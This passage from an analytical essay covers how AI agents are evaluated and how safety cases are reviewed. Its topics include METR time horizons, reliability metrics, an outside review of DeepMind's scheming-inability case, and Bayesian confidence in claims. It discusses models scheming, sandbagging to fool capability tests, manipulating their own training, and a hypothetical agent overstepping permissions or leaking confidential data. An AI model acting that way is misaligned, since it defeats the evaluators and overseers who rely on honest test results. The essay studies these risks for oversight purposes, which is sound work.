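chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵝ),

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1 and the chance of success is one half. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most probable.

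For Claude Opus 4.5, h is 289 minutes. The curve reaches 80% when (t / h)ᵝ is 1/4, which happens at 27 minutes, so β is about 0.58. We can then use h and β to calculate the horizon for other success rates.

| Success rate required | Longest task, according to the curve |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes |
| 95% | about 2 minutes |
| 99% | about 7 seconds |

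Only the first two rows are METR's estimates. The other rows show how quickly the horizon shrinks, and the last one is unreliable. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The 50% is also easy to misread. According to METR, it means something between a model solving half of the tasks of that length every time and having an even chance on each of them. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, attempted tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always solved about a third of them, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that could identify in advance the tasks it always solves would have a much more dependable tool than one that works half the time.

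The curve can also fit the data poorly. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the method, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but got a 50% horizon of only 59 minutes. It passed none of the tasks lasting two to four hours, and those failures lowered the whole curve.

A model's 50% horizon can even fall when its results improve. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) took Claude Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the curve, which then falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve can be steeper and fall to 50% at a shorter one.

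### A penalty that worked like a prior

The same post describes a mistake that METR had corrected on 3 March 2026. When fitting curves to the results, its software had applied a penalty proportional to β², which made every curve slightly flatter than the best fit. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

A small change in slope can greatly change the task length at which the curve falls to 50%. Suppose the results show clearly that a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, but include few longer tasks. The curve falls to 50% at 10.1 hours with a slope of 0.6, and at 12.4 hours with a slope of 0.55. For weak models, which fail most of the tasks, flattening the curve tends to move the 50% point towards shorter tasks instead.

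The penalty was mathematically equivalent to a prior. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, and the logarithm of a bell-shaped prior centred on zero is a constant minus a multiple of β², the squared slope. Fitting the curve with the penalty therefore gives the most plausible slope for someone who began by expecting slopes near zero, meaning that a model does about as well on tasks that take a day as on tasks that take a minute. Nobody at METR believed this, and METR says that pulling slopes towards zero was not well motivated.

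Like a prior on the failure rate, this choice made the most difference where data were scarcest. That was the case for the strongest models, which passed so many tasks that few long ones remained to show at what length their success rate would drop.

METR also tested a more sensible assumption about slopes, that all models share the same one, which amounts to a very strong prior. It left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted curves to the rest, and checked how well those curves predicted the omitted results. Assuming a shared slope gave better predictions than any other approach METR tried, including the standard one. So an assumption can improve an estimate, and testers can sometimes check whether it does.

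Other choices changed the results more than the mistake had. Excluding publicly available tasks reduced Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, although Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them. Allowing for errors in the estimated task lengths might reduce that horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of this. Most reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons, and many raised their 80% horizons, so a single correction could make a model look worse on one measure and better on the other.

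Nearly all the alternatives stayed within METR's confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. METR thinks the selection of tasks matters more than the analysis. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* update increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). In another post from January 2026, one of the main researchers behind the method warns that many people overstate the precision of the measurements (METR, 2026).

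The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), found that accounting for people's failed attempts at the tasks raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is reassuring for forecasters, because an error that inflates every model's horizon by the same proportion does not change the doubling time. A stable trend is less helpful to a company deciding whether a particular agent can do a particular job.

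### At least once, or every time

Testers who run each task several times can report how often the system succeeds at least once in k tries (pass@k) or how often it succeeds in all k (pass^k). If a system has a 90% chance of success on each of eight independent tries, the chance that it fails all eight is 0.1⁸, or one in a hundred million, and the chance that it succeeds in all eight is 0.9⁸, or 43%. A system with a 99% chance of success on each try succeeds in all eight only 92% of the time.

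"At least once" is a fair measure when someone can easily pick out the successful attempt, as when a programmer runs each version of a piece of code and keeps the one that works. "Every time" suits an agent that works unattended, because nobody is there to discard the bad attempts. For harmful behaviour, "at least once" is the cautious measure and "every time" is the flattering one. If the invoice agent oversteps on 1% of runs, the chance that it oversteps at least once in eight runs is 7.7%, while the chance that it oversteps in all eight is practically zero.

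The share of tasks an agent solves at least once in several tries doesn't show its average success rate, and neither does the share it solves every time. Suppose a developer reports that its agent solved 90% of a large set of tasks at least once in eight tries. The agent might solve those tasks every time and never solve the others, which would make its average success rate 90%. It might instead have a 25% chance on every try at every task, because the chance of at least one success in eight is then 1 − 0.75⁸, which is also about 90%. The average success rate could be anywhere between 25% and 90%. Reporting both measures would distinguish these two cases, because the share of tasks solved on all eight tries would be 90% in the first and almost zero in the second.

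A perfect "every time" score also leaves room for doubt when there are few runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports results from UK AISI's hardest simulated attack on a company network. GPT-6.2 Astra completed the attack in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and an infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth. Even with 12 successes in 12 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 22%.

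Leaving out the interrupted run seems right, since the fault had nothing to do with the model. If UK AISI had counted it as a failure, the score would have been 11 out of 12. A setup error also gave both models more initial access to internal systems than the researchers had intended in every run, so the scores describe an attacker who is already inside the network. UK AISI disclosed the error and plans to test starting positions inside and outside the network separately.

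### Reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that an average success rate hides most of what people mean by reliability. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can be catastrophic, they divide reliability into four parts, which they measure with twelve metrics. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with changes such as a reworded request or a broken tool. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm follows.

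Their metric for consistent outcomes shows how consistency differs from accuracy. An agent that succeeds in a share p of its runs at a task scores (2p − 1)², which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Suppose one agent always solves half of its tasks and never solves the others, while another has an even chance of success on every run. Both are 50% accurate, but over five runs of each task, the first scores 1 for consistency and the second averages 0.2 (it can't score 0 because it can't succeed in exactly half of five runs). An agent that fails at everything also scores 1, so the metric means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

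The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA had 165 tasks that involved web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and τ-bench simulated airline customer service. The models attempted each task five times, then faced reworded instructions, altered data formats and deliberately broken tools.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over those two years, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when someone rephrased the request.

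Recent models' confidence did match their success rates more closely, although on GAIA it had not become noticeably better at distinguishing wrong answers from correct ones. The latest models also broke fewer rules. On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The overall score is a plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Two of the three measures of robustness were already near their maximum for most models, so they had little room to rise, which may partly explain why the average barely moved. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of the average because good scores elsewhere could hide a rare catastrophe. For the invoice agent, overstepping would come under safety, so a reviewer who looked only at the overall score would not learn whether the agent overstepped, which is all the tests were meant to find out.

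The study used two benchmarks, connected the models to tools in only one way on each, and had a language model judge rule-breaking, so its exact scores may not carry over to other agents. The narrower finding, that accuracy can rise a good deal without consistency rising with it, is better supported, so Ruth and Daniel can't infer one from the other.

### Tasks that testers can score

Flaws in the benchmark itself can also distort scores. Earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues removed these tasks, the agents' accuracy generally rose significantly, and their confidence appeared to match their results much better. An agent that solves a task and says it is confident will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Removing the tasks did not reliably improve consistency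 or robustness.

Before scoring or reporting anything, testers decide which tasks to include, and they tend to favour ones that a computer can mark. The commentator Ramez Naam argues that this selects for clear-cut work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he says that data from inside OpenAI and Google show that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests. The gap shows that a time horizon measured on one set of tasks may reveal little about performance on another. It doesn't show that METR mismeasured its own tasks, because the companies' figures cover different work and use a different definition of success.

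METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), began to widen its selection of tasks by adding much longer and more open-ended ones. Models kept improving quickly on tasks where a computer could check the answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

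The invoice agent's testers chose a breach that is easy to score, since they can check a log to see whether the agent opened a file. Judging whether an email to a supplier gave away something confidential would be much harder. If they left such emails out of the scoring for that reason, the agent could pass all 50 tests while leaking information in several of them.

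## What have reviews of AI safety cases shown about reviewers' judgement?

The experiments described so far asked people to judge one record at a time, but a reviewer of a safety case has to judge a long argument that draws on many records and on assumptions about what they mean. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe what happened when six outsiders reviewed a safety case for a real AI model.

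### Six outsiders and one safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. It said a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities. The model's failure on these tests was the reassuring result, whereas the invoice agent's reviewers were reassured when it passed.

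The review team had experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and evaluations, though some members had never worked on a safety case before. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the work started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with the team. (METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, with more involvement from the developer.)

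The reviewers first read the safety case separately and wrote down their doubts. They then identified the system and decision it covered, listed ways in which a model could cause severe harm, checked each step of the argument and weighed the evidence. Finally, they wrote three "counter-cases", arguing that the safety case did not justify deploying the model.

Many of the gaps the reviewers found were in the claim itself. In the main diagram, the claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". In the text, the claim was weaker, that the model was "almost certainly incapable", and the discussion covered only harm from scheming. Google DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own definition, which included any single incident that cost more than $1 billion. The safety case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within Google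 DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Google DeepMind also set no measurable conditions for when the safety case would stop applying, even though developers want to improve some of the abilities that would undermine it, such as planning and understanding its situation, because they make a model more useful.

The evidence for some premises was thin. One premise was that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Google DeepMind labelled the evidence for it "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph saying that such oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company.

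The reviewers offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, and both incidents were accidents, so they don't show how easily a saboteur could have done the same. But the CrowdStrike failure shows that ordinary checks can miss a disastrous change, which is enough to cast doubt on the premise.

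### How the reviewers weighed the tests

For each test result, two of the reviewers asked how much more likely that result would be if the claim were true than if it were false, which is the comparison used in Bayes' rule. They answered in words such as "weak" and "moderate" because they thought numbers would be too subjective. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did not reliably show the behaviour the tests measured, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. They found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they did not find its results directly useful.

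They observed that nine of the eleven tasks Google DeepMind used to test situational awareness required the model to realise that it could not finish without changing a configuration file. Counting such similar tasks separately can overstate the evidence. Suppose that a model without situational awareness is twice as likely to fail each task as a model with it. Eleven independent failures would then favour the conclusion that the model lacks situational awareness by 2¹¹ to 1, or 2,048 to 1. If the nine similar tasks always have the same outcome, they count as one, and the ratio is only 2³ to 1, or 8 to 1. A reviewer told only that the model failed all eleven tasks could not tell which figure was closer.

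### What a single review can reveal

The reviewers expect outside review to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and interpret evidence in ways that support existing beliefs. They set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy, an approach they took from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. They recommend that reviewers form their own view of the dangers before reading the developer's, and work alone before comparing notes, so that neither the developer nor a colleague influences their first judgement.

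However, this was a case study, not an experiment on reviewers. One team reviewed one safety case, and no other team reviewed a different version or used a different method. There is also no independent answer against which to check the team's doubts. The effect of the document therefore can't be separated from the effects of the reviewers' prior beliefs and their decision to look for faults. The authors were also assessing a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped to develop.

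Many of the concerns in the final review were already on the lists the reviewers made at first reading, and members with more experience of AI and safety work spotted problems more readily. When the team returned to these lists at the end, it found a few significant doubts that the structured analysis had failed to develop. One was about the assumption that a model either can or can't scheme, when it might be only partly able to.

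The verdict also depended on the purpose the reviewers assumed for the document. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or had published it as exploratory research. They chose to apply the standards for a deployment decision and found important gaps. They also called its evaluations thoughtful and its argument unusually explicit, so they might well have judged it more favourably as research. Applying different standards to different decisions is reasonable, but a reader who knew only the verdict could mistake a judgement about the document's purpose for one about the model.

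### Why a more thorough case can score lower

The DeepMind reviewers did not give a figure for their overall confidence because they thought the argument needed repair first. Steve Barrett, who led that review, had already studied how to calculate such a figure. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied two methods to part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim in that part was that the developer would detect any use of an AI system for a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days.

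The claim depends on three others. Monitoring has to detect every new type of attack within one day, staff have to update the safety case within five days, and the developer has to take the system offline within one more day. For each of these, a reviewer must judge both the evidence and the reasoning that links it to the claim. The reviewer must also judge whether the three claims together are enough, for a total of seven judgements.

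The product method multiplies the seven probabilities, and is correct if they are independent. The sum-of-doubts method adds the chances that each part is wrong and subtracts the total from 100%. With the paper's illustrative figures, which included 60%, 90% and 80% for the three pieces of evidence, the product method gave about 20%. The doubts added up to more than 100%, so the sum-of-doubts method gave zero. To be 95% sure of the seven-day claim, which was only a small piece of a full safety case, a reviewer using either method would have to be about 99.3% sure of each of the seven parts.

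Confidence in a safety case's conclusion should fall as the number of claims it depends on grows. If it depends on ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The sum-of-doubts method, which subtracts the 5% doubt about each claim from 100%, gives 50%. A reviewer could therefore find every claim convincing and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

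These methods can also give more thorough safety cases lower scores. Suppose one safety case for the invoice agent makes three claims, and Ruth is 95% sure of each. The product is 86%. A second version adds two claims, that the tests resemble real use and that the checking program notices every overstep. If Ruth is 95% sure of those as well, the product falls to 77%. The first version scores higher only because it relies on the same two assumptions without stating them. Barrett and colleagues report that the method's inventors, Bloomfield and John Rushby, would let assessors raise the score by hand to reward smaller and better-justified steps. Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare.

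They also criticise the assumption of independence. The same budget and team may support monitoring, updates and shutdown, so a developer that is bad at one may be bad at all three. A quick update leaves more time for the shutdown, and the decision to shut down depends on what the monitoring finds. (The paper says that the sum-of-doubts method assumes independence too, but its result is a valid lower limit however the claims are related, provided that the individual probabilities are right.)

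They propose using Bayesian belief networks, which map how claims depend on one another and account for those links in the calculation. They also suggest supporting a claim with two sources of evidence that work in different ways, and building a probability target into the argument, for example by claiming that the chance of a given amount of harm is below a stated limit.

To get the individual probabilities, the researchers adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and estimate again. Their panel was 50 copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini playing roles such as economist or policy analyst. On 100 forecasting questions whose answers were already known, the panel's probabilities matched how often events happened more closely than those from the forecasting site Metaculus.

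The panel then judged eight doubts about the cyberattack safety case. It gave seven of them a 62% to 73% chance of being justified, and gave the eighth, that models might scheme, a 19% chance. The estimates varied little when the researchers repeated the procedure ten times, which shows that the method is repeatable, not that the estimates are accurate. Fifty copies of one model have the same training, so they may all make the same mistake. The method also gives more weight to copies whose answers change less between rounds, which would favour a copy that kept repeating its error.

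Many methods existed for gaining confidence in safety cases, but researchers knew little about whether people who assess these cases for a living used them. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) set out to study this in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*

### When pieces of evidence share an error

A shared error can make a reviewer too cautious or too confident, depending on how the argument uses the evidence. The table shows the chance that a safety case with ten claims succeeds if each claim has a 95% chance of being true.

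| How the claims can fail | The case needs all ten claims | The case needs only one of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Never more than one at a time | 50% | 100% |
| Independently | 60% | Almost 100% (fails about once in 10 trillion) |
| Only all together | 95% | 95% |

When claims tend to fail together, assuming they are independent makes an argument that needs every claim look weaker than it is, and can make an argument that needs only one of them look much stronger than it is.

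Google DeepMind's safety case partly relied on backup of this kind, because it needed the model to lack only one of the two abilities. Suppose the stealth tests and the awareness tests each have a 10% chance of being misleading. If the two are independent, the chance that both mislead is 1%. But a model could deliberately do badly in both sets of tests, which researchers call sandbagging. If there is a 5% chance of sandbagging, and this accounts for half of the 10% for each set, the chance that both mislead is 5.3%. Google DeepMind had listed sandbagging as a possible problem for both sets.

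*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, the paper by UK AISI researchers discussed earlier, applies this argument to whole bodies of research. It describes a hypothetical case in which AI agents have written ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming. All ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. Even if each paper is right given its stated uncertainty, a reviewer who treats them as independent will be overconfident.

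A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the error could be. Suppose each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. Ten independent papers would then favour safety by 1,024 to 1, and a reviewer who started at even odds would end with a 0.1% chance that the model is scheming. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is wrong, a scheming model is as likely as a safe one to produce the ten results. The evidence can then never favour safety by more than 10 to 1, however many papers the agents write, and the reviewer should end with about a 9% chance that the model is scheming.

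The UK AISI researchers think AI-generated research would make this problem worse, because agents that share training and parameters are likely to share errors. A large collection of papers could also contain links that nobody notices. Some assumptions might fail suddenly. For instance, if a new model learned to manipulate its own training, it would undermine every paper that had ruled this out. Asking an agent to pick out a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but reviewers would then have to trust the agent's choice.

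The paper makes a theoretical argument and doesn't measure how often real safety assessments go wrong in this way. It also mentions belief networks, which can help with the links that reviewers know about but can't represent an assumption that nobody has recognised.

Human reviewers can also share errors, and the paper lists their common biases as a source of correlated uncertainty. If six reviewers all trust the same theory, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent reviewers. Reading the case separately stops them from copying each other but doesn't remove beliefs they already share.

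### The dispute over confirmation bias

Safety engineers have argued for years about one such bias, a tendency to conclude that the system is safe. Britain lost a Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes the official report by Charles Haddon-Cave, who found that the aircraft's safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". According to MIT's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, Haddon-Cave considered the use of safety cases a major contributor to the accident and described a "culture of paper safety".

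Leveson is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. She argues that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, first published in 2011, she also claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates" (quoted in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*). That comparison is weak evidence about bias, because offshore drilling may be more dangerous than work in other industries whatever paperwork a regulator requires.

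Supporters of safety cases accept some of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the risk of confirmation bias credible, though they reject some other criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), say that confirmation bias is a natural concern because the people building a safety case are trying to support the system. They consider competent outside reviewers a good defence, but note that outside reviews are usually occasional and mostly happen towards the end. They also warn that excessive caution can lead people to reject good systems.

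Others doubt that the bias affects assessors. A contributor to a 2014 mailing-list discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, had seen the same people present the same equipment under safety-case rules and under civil aviation rules, and noticed no systematic difference in how assessors approached the two. This is one engineer's impression, and the comparison would not reveal a bias present under both sets of rules. The contributor added that a system can be safe even if the argument for its safety has many flaws. Likewise, the DeepMind review found weaknesses in the safety argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not show that the model was dangerous.

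A reviewer who sets out to find faults is also biased. Barrett and Fox's team accept this and compare developers and critics to opposing lawyers, whose biases largely correct each other. In their example, an outside review found that a missile defence system was at risk of launching by accident. Someone involved credited the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. But the comparison leaves out the judge, who has to decide which side's argument is stronger, and whose prior and reading of the evidence still matter.

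Most of this dispute concerns the people who write safety cases, but reviewers face pressures too. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes reviewers searching for the argument in documents of several hundred pages, and warns that this may lead them to review superficially and focus on presentation. Wording could influence such reviews the most. *Gaining Confidence in Goal-based Safety Cases* lists other things that affect an assessor's confidence, including the novelty of the argument, the size of the system and the experience of the people involved. These can be relevant evidence, but the paper says they often remain implicit, much like an unstated prior.

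### Do professionals judge differently?

The experiments with lay people on wording and stated reliability would matter less for safety cases if training protected professionals from the same effects. The evidence described so far is mixed. People who knew basketball well showed a weaker framing effect, but experienced engineers and managers still made different funding decisions when the wording changed.

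Researchers have studied legal judges much more than safety assessors. Both have to reach a verdict from conflicting evidence that other people have prepared. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews experiments in which judges and jurors considered invented cases. The experiments found framing effects, confirmation bias and anchoring, in which a number someone has already seen pulls their estimate towards it. A prosecutor's sentencing demand could act as an anchor, and a developer's claim of 99.9% reliability might do the same to Ruth and Daniel. The experiments also found evidence that people neglected base rates, the background frequencies that should inform a prior.

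Records of real decisions also show signs of anchoring in sentencing and very large differences between the decisions of asylum judges who received cases at random. In some sequences of decisions, one outcome made the opposite outcome more likely in the next case, which is consistent with the gambler's fallacy. These studies suggest that professional experience does not remove such biases, but they don't establish that judges are as biased as lay people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also did not search the literature systematically.

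Professionals may also misdescribe how they decide. Judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail, but in a 1975 study they seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a 2001 experiment, a simple two-factor rule best described the decisions of about three quarters of the participants. If safety reviewers are similar, asking them is not enough to establish whether a report's wording influenced them.

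Some experts do better than others. In one study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, which covered only 62 bail judges, a minority beat an algorithm's recommendations, apparently because they were better at picking out the relevant details of a case. Feedback may also improve judgement. Lay people predicted reoffending fairly well in an experiment where they learned the answer after each case, and considerably worse in experiments where they did not. Safety reviewers rarely get such feedback, since a system with a very low failure rate may run for years before anyone can tell whether they judged it correctly.

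Professional risk analysts resemble safety reviewers more closely than judges do. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues) reports an experiment with most of the national risk analysts in one European country. Training reduced the analysts' confirmation bias, which implies that they showed some without it.

Engineers have long recognised the gap in the evidence. Strigini's *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits* (1996) described engineering judgement as "informal inference from complex evidence" and asked what psychology could teach engineers about it. He argued that decision makers depend on it most when safety requirements are strict, because they often lack more solid evidence. Wording and unstated priors can therefore influence a verdict most in the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

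No published experiment appears to have given safety case reviewers the same evidence while varying their prior assumptions or the wording. Hobbs (2015) says in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. That finding is about producing safety cases, so it doesn't show how much different prior assumptions or wording would change a reviewer's verdict.

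## How can a review limit the influence of framing and unstated priors?

Suppose the company builds a second agent, which answers suppliers' emails. Testers send it 300 emails, and in one reply the agent reveals a price another supplier had quoted in confidence. The safety case claims that the agent leaks confidential information in fewer than 1% of replies. Before the tests, the company decided to use the agent only if its reviewers were at least 90% sure of this claim. Ruth and Daniel review the case with a colleague, Helen.

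One failure in 300 is a rate of 0.33%, well below 1%, but the reviewers disagree about how strongly this result shows that the true rate is below 1%. Daniel has seen other developers' email agents leak information about one time in ten, and he counts that experience as 2 failures in 20 trials, or Beta(2, 18). Helen knows nothing about email agents and uses the uniform prior. Ruth counts what she knows of the company's earlier email software as 1 failure in 100 trials, or Beta(1, 99).

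| Reviewer | Expected failure rate before the tests | Chance that the claim is true before the tests | Chance after 1 failure in 300 | Further clean tests needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel, Beta(2, 18) | 10% | 1.5% | 62% | 212 |
| Helen, uniform | 50% | 1% | 80% | 87 |
| Ruth, Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 63% | 91% | None |

Readers can check these figures with Bayes's balls. If 301 balls stop at random places on a table, the position of the second ball from the left follows Beta(2, 300), which is Helen's posterior. That ball lies in the leftmost 1% of the table only if at least two balls do. The chance that none do is 0.99³⁰¹, or 4.9%, and the chance that exactly one does is 301 × 0.01 × 0.99³⁰⁰, or 14.8%, so the probability that the claim is true is 80.4%. The same method works for Daniel with the third of 319 balls and for Ruth with the second of 399.

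Helen expected far more failures than Daniel did, yet she ends up more confident in the claim. Her prior carries only as much weight as two trials, so the 300 test results far outweigh it. Daniel's prior includes two failures, while the tests produced only one.

If the company had asked for 60% confidence, all three reviewers would accept the claim. At 75% Daniel would reject it, at 90% only Ruth would accept it, and at 95% nobody would. After the tests, their average estimates of the failure rate are 0.94%, 0.66% and 0.50%. A report that gave only these averages would hide the disagreement, because all three are below 1%.

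### Writing down a prior before seeing the results

If Ruth chose her prior after reading the test results, she could unknowingly choose one that gives an acceptable answer. Medical researchers guard against this when planning trials of treatments for rare diseases. At a meeting described in *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials*, specialists spent the first day stating what they expected from two treatments, without reference to a related trial's results.

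*Remote, real-time expert elicitation to determine the prior probability distribution* describes a similar exercise for a trial in infants with bronchiolitis, a lung infection. Each expert gave the lowest plausible, most likely and highest plausible values, which the researchers converted into a beta prior. The researchers aimed to recruit 10 to 20 experts and excluded anyone extensively involved in the trial. A safety review could similarly exclude the developer's staff.

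The full procedure takes a lot of time and work. *Elicitation of expert prior opinion to design the BARJDM trial* describes a two-day meeting with two statisticians, who gave a talk on Bayesian reasoning and had the experts practise by guessing the proportion of black blocks in a jar. The experts then filled in a questionnaire alone, and each reviewed their answers privately with a statistician. Daniel needed only two numbers, but without similar help he may have picked numbers that don't match what he believes.

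These trials show that experts can state priors in advance, but not that doing so improves their judgements. Even when people state a prior, they often fail to combine it correctly with the evidence, as Howe and colleagues found in a task with bags of chips. A review should therefore calculate the update in a spreadsheet.

Asking for a prior might also change how people reason about the data. *Bayesian-Assisted Inference from Visualized Data* (2020) examined this in a preregistered experiment in which some groups stated a prior and others did not. The researchers could not calculate how much a person should have updated their beliefs without knowing that person's prior. For the groups that had not stated one, they therefore used a common prior learned from many other participants, and they compared only the groups' overall behaviour. A trial with safety reviewers would have the same problem,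 with far fewer people to average over.

A developer could abuse this measure by supplying a favourable prior. With Beta(1, 499), the probability that the claim is true would be 99.7% after the tests, but 99.3% before them. Reviewers can catch this by asking for the probability before testing. They should ask Ruth for hers too, since she was 63% sure before the agent had answered any emails. The tests multiplied her odds on the claim by about 6 and Helen's by about 400.

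A fixed rule for setting the prior would take the choice away from the developer. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) uses such a rule to predict how AI systems will do on benchmark questions from a small number of results. It sets the prior's mean to the success rate in public evaluations and gives the prior the weight of two trials. If the public success rate is m and the system has succeeded s times in n trials, the estimate is (2m + s) / (2 + n), which is the rule of succession when m is one half.

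This works less well for rare failures. If public results showed a 5% failure rate, the rule would give a Beta(0.1, 1.9) prior, and the chance that the email agent meets its target would be 94%, higher than Ruth's. That prior has so little weight and such a low average that most of its probability is close to zero, so the claim would have had a 69% chance of being true before any tests.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a paper on automated driving, recommends the principle of indifference until there is an accepted way to build knowledge into a prior. It argues that the prior strongly influences the outcome, and that even small software changes can make experience with earlier systems a poor guide. That is a good reason to question Ruth's 100 trials, but indifference doesn't determine a single prior. For the email agent, the uniform prior gives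 80% and the Jeffreys prior gives 89%.

### Reporting successes and failures together

The safety case could say that the agent "leaked confidential information in 1 of 300 replies and did not in the other 299". This is a few words longer, but it gives readers both numbers instead of only the one the company preferred to mention. Counts are better than percentages because a failure rate of 0.33% could mean 1 failure in 300 tests or 10 in 3,000. Helen would be 80% sure of the claim after the shorter record and more than 99.99% sure after the longer one.

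Gigerenzer (2014) recommends that doctors do something similar by telling patients that five years after an operation, 90% of people are alive and 10% are dead, because framing effects tend to disappear when people get full information. Kreiner and Gamliel (2015), in *Looking at Both Sides of the Coin*, report that giving both figures weakens attribute framing in speech as well as in writing, even though listeners can't go back over a message. A systematic review, *Describing treatment effects to patients*, is more cautious, concluding that presenting results in more than one way may give a balanced view. It also found framing effects less convincing in the better studies, so there may be less bias to remove than the early research suggested.

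Other results suggest that giving both positive and negative figures may not remove framing effects. In an experiment reported in *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw only survival figures and people who saw both survival and mortality figures were more inclined to choose surgery than people who saw only mortality figures. Giving both therefore seems to have had much the same effect as giving the positive figure alone. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* reports that complete descriptions do not remove framing effects in choices between a certain and a risky option. Reviewers of a safety case judge a record, which is closer to the attribute framing that Kreiner and Gamliel studied, but nobody appears to have tested the effect of giving these reviewers both figures.

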